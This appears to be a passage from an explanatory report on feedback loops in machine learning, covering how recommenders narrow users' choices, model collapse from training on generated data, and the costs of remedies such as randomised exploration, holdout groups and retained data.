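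However, the same decline occurred when users never followed a recommendation, so recommendations cannot be its only cause. The rule for users' own choices may explain it, since 80% of the items they considered were either popular overall or already familiar to them. The evidence of narrowing across the whole population is stronger. On the Amazon data, purchases were concentrated on fewer items when users followed recommendations more often. With one recommender, a measure of concentration that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. With three of the recommenders, the overlap between users' purchases more than doubled.

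*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment at Spotify. Some users received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and others received podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It also changed the kinds of content users looked for on their own, which is direct evidence that the system altered its users' behaviour.

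| Comparison | Variety for each person | Variety across everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon simulation, more use of recommendations | Small changes, mostly upwards | Lower |
| Last.fm simulation, more use of recommendations | Higher | Little change |
| Spotify, personalised instead of popular podcasts | 11.5% lower | 6.0% higher |

The Amazon simulation and the Spotify experiment reached different results on both kinds of variety, perhaps partly because they had different comparison groups. The simulation compared following recommendations with choosing freely, whereas everyone in the Spotify experiment received recommendations. Recommending the same popular podcasts to a whole demographic group makes its members more alike, so personalisation could easily increase variety across users.

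Field experiments also disagree with each other. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that news-site readers with personalised recommendations read a wider range of articles each day, and that the daily average popularity of the articles they clicked fell by over 44%.

None of these field results isolates the effect of retraining. Doing so would require comparing two copies of the same recommender, one retrained on its own records and the other on records it had not influenced. The evidence suggests that feedback loops can concentrate attention, particularly with some algorithms, but does not establish that they generally do.

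### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety when generative models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Gal and colleagues made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They found that indiscriminate training on generated text irreversibly removed the rare parts of the original distribution.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose it learns only the average and spread of reply lengths from 100 human replies. It generates 100 new lengths, the next model learns from those, and so on. A sample of 100 usually misses the extremes, and the standard estimate of the variance is on average 1% too low. If each batch replaces the last, these losses compound, and the expected variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500.

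Keeping all the old data greatly changes the result. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studied this kind of model with accumulating data. Its bound implies that, starting from 100 real examples, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if every later example is generated.

Accumulation alone does not correct the errors in the first dataset, because the generated data repeats them. Turgeman and Tirer give an exact condition for reaching the truth, even if training cannot tell real examples from generated ones:

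```
Σ over rounds  (new real examples in the round / all examples so far)  = ∞
```

With batches of equal size, any constant share of real data is enough, even 1%. The share can also shrink slowly, but a share of 1/*t* in round *t* shrinks too fast.

Convergence can still be very slow. Turgeman and Tirer found that the estimated average converges at the best possible rate when less than half of each batch is generated, and ever more slowly as the generated share approaches 100%. In a related model by Hardt, the distance from the truth after *t* rounds shrinks in proportion to *t*^(−*r*), where *r* is the share of each batch that is real. Halving that distance takes four times as many total rounds if half of each batch is real, and 1,024 times as many if a tenth is real.

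Discarding old data would correct early errors faster in Hardt's model. If one-tenth of the data is real and the rest comes only from the latest model, the distance halves in about seven rounds. But Hardt assumes unlimited data in each round, which removes the sampling losses that cause collapse. Keeping all the data therefore protects rare cases but preserves old mistakes for longer.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

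Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they mean different things by it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. It argues that the most alarming predictions come from unrealistic experiments, many of which delete all the data after each round.

Theoretical results also support the pessimistic view. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) emphasises keeping a high proportion of real data. Some of these results are compatible with the optimistic ones, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

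Large-scale experiments have had mixed results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic data need not harm a language model, and that a good mixture with natural text could help substantially. However, training on textbook-style synthetic text produced patterns like those of model collapse. Results from one round also provide little evidence about the effects of many rounds.

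The best-supported view is that replacing all real data with model output is dangerous, but that accumulating data with a steady supply of new real data prevents unlimited decline in the settings studied so far. It is less clear how much quality a large model loses in the process. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions, and that biased selection of examples can speed up collapse.

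The web still contains a lot of human writing. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on about 9% of .com pages in early 2026, roughly double the share in late 2024. It found such signs on over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

In a company's own logs, by contrast, the agent writes nearly all the replies. Training a new version to imitate them is close to training on generated data alone, even if a filter keeps only the successful ones. The customers' messages and the state of their printers are real, so training on outcomes adds new information every round. Ratings are less independent of the agent than outcomes are. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which a system's outputs shape users' preferences, which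 then determine which outputs enter the next training set.

### What the remedies fix and cost

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise a small share of actions | Missing records of actions the policy avoids | Some users get a worse choice |
| Leave a group of users on an old version | Telling self-caused changes from outside ones | The group misses improvements |
| Keep the original data | Loss of rare cases, and some oscillations | Old facts and mistakes persist |
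| Shorten the rounds | Out-of-date training data | Less time for tests and slow outcomes |
| Lengthen the rounds | Runaway loops, by slowing them | Known faults stay in service longer |

To get more precise estimates, the company has to randomise more conversations, which leaves more problems unsolved. Suppose the support service has a million conversations a week and four safe actions to choose from. The current agent solves 68% of problems, and a random choice would solve 50%. Randomising 0.1% of conversations gives 250 records of each action, with a standard error of about three percentage points for each action's success rate, and leaves about 180 more problems unsolved each week. Randomising 2% reduces the standard error to 0.7 points but leaves 3,600 more unsolved.

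Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, measured the benefits of exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. They reserved some places for new and little-watched videos, chosen for similarity to what each user had watched before. A video stopped qualifying once it had enough positive reactions. Over the next three months, 48% to 54% more videos passed thresholds ranging from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions than in the comparison group. Exploration also caused a beneficial shift in the supply of videos, as video makers in the test group produced more that found an audience. This widened the gap in early successes over time.

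An ordinary A/B test would have missed the gain because both groups share one catalogue. A video discovered by one group becomes available to the other, while the group that tries unfamiliar videos loses engagement in the short term. The team therefore divided the videos as well as the users. In a separate four-week test, they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users, and the drop in the number of satisfied daily users grew over time. This suggests that a larger catalogue helps users, although adding videos may not have the exact opposite effect of removing them.

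Some feedback loops need less intervention. People click items at the top of a page partly because of the items' position. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) corrected an online shop's training data for this effect, which spread attention more evenly across items without reducing engagement or revenue.

To see what users would be like if the system had never influenced them, a company needs to leave one group on an old version, or without the system, for a long time. Randomised actions do not show this. If the troubleshooting script starts failing in both groups, the cause is probably outside the system, but if it fails only for users of the newer versions, the system probably caused the change. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which 5% of customers received recommendations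 based on popularity, while the other 95% used the company's usual recommender.

The comparison group's policy must not learn from everyone else's records. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains that shared training data lets one group's behaviour change the other group's algorithm, and that full separation is often infeasible. A frozen old policy avoids this problem because it does not train, but its users fall further behind with each release. Measuring the interference directly also carries business risk. *BAFF* (2026), on advertising auctions, describes a test that first gives all traffic to one reference model. The team limited this stage to two days and the final comparison to three because of this risk, although longer periods would have given better estimates.

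Storing the original data is inexpensive, and training on it can also steady a loop that overcorrects. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges in more cases when it includes data from earlier rounds. In the earlier formula, an *e* of −1.1 means that outcomes move against the prediction, as when drivers avoid a road that is predicted to be busy. Training on the latest batch alone produces ever larger swings, but averaging the last two batches makes the prediction settle at about 0.48. With an *e* of +1.1, the prediction still diverges under the same averaging, but more slowly.

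The length of a round mostly affects how fast the loop runs. With *e* at 0.5, weekly retraining comes within 1% of the stable point in seven weeks, while quarterly retraining takes 21 months. With *e* at 1.1, the prediction in the formula rises from 0 to 4.6 minutes after a year of quarterly rounds, and to more than 1,400 minutes after a year of weekly rounds. Short rounds, such as Cursor's five-hour rounds, keep the training data close to the current policy, but they also repeat a harmful loop more often.

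These figures are based on the assumption that users react fully within each round. Perdomo and colleagues likewise assume that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before it. If customers take three months to change their habits, a weekly round mostly records their reactions to earlier versions. A company can still release weekly to fix known faults, but it should judge the loop over several months, against users who stayed on the old version throughout.
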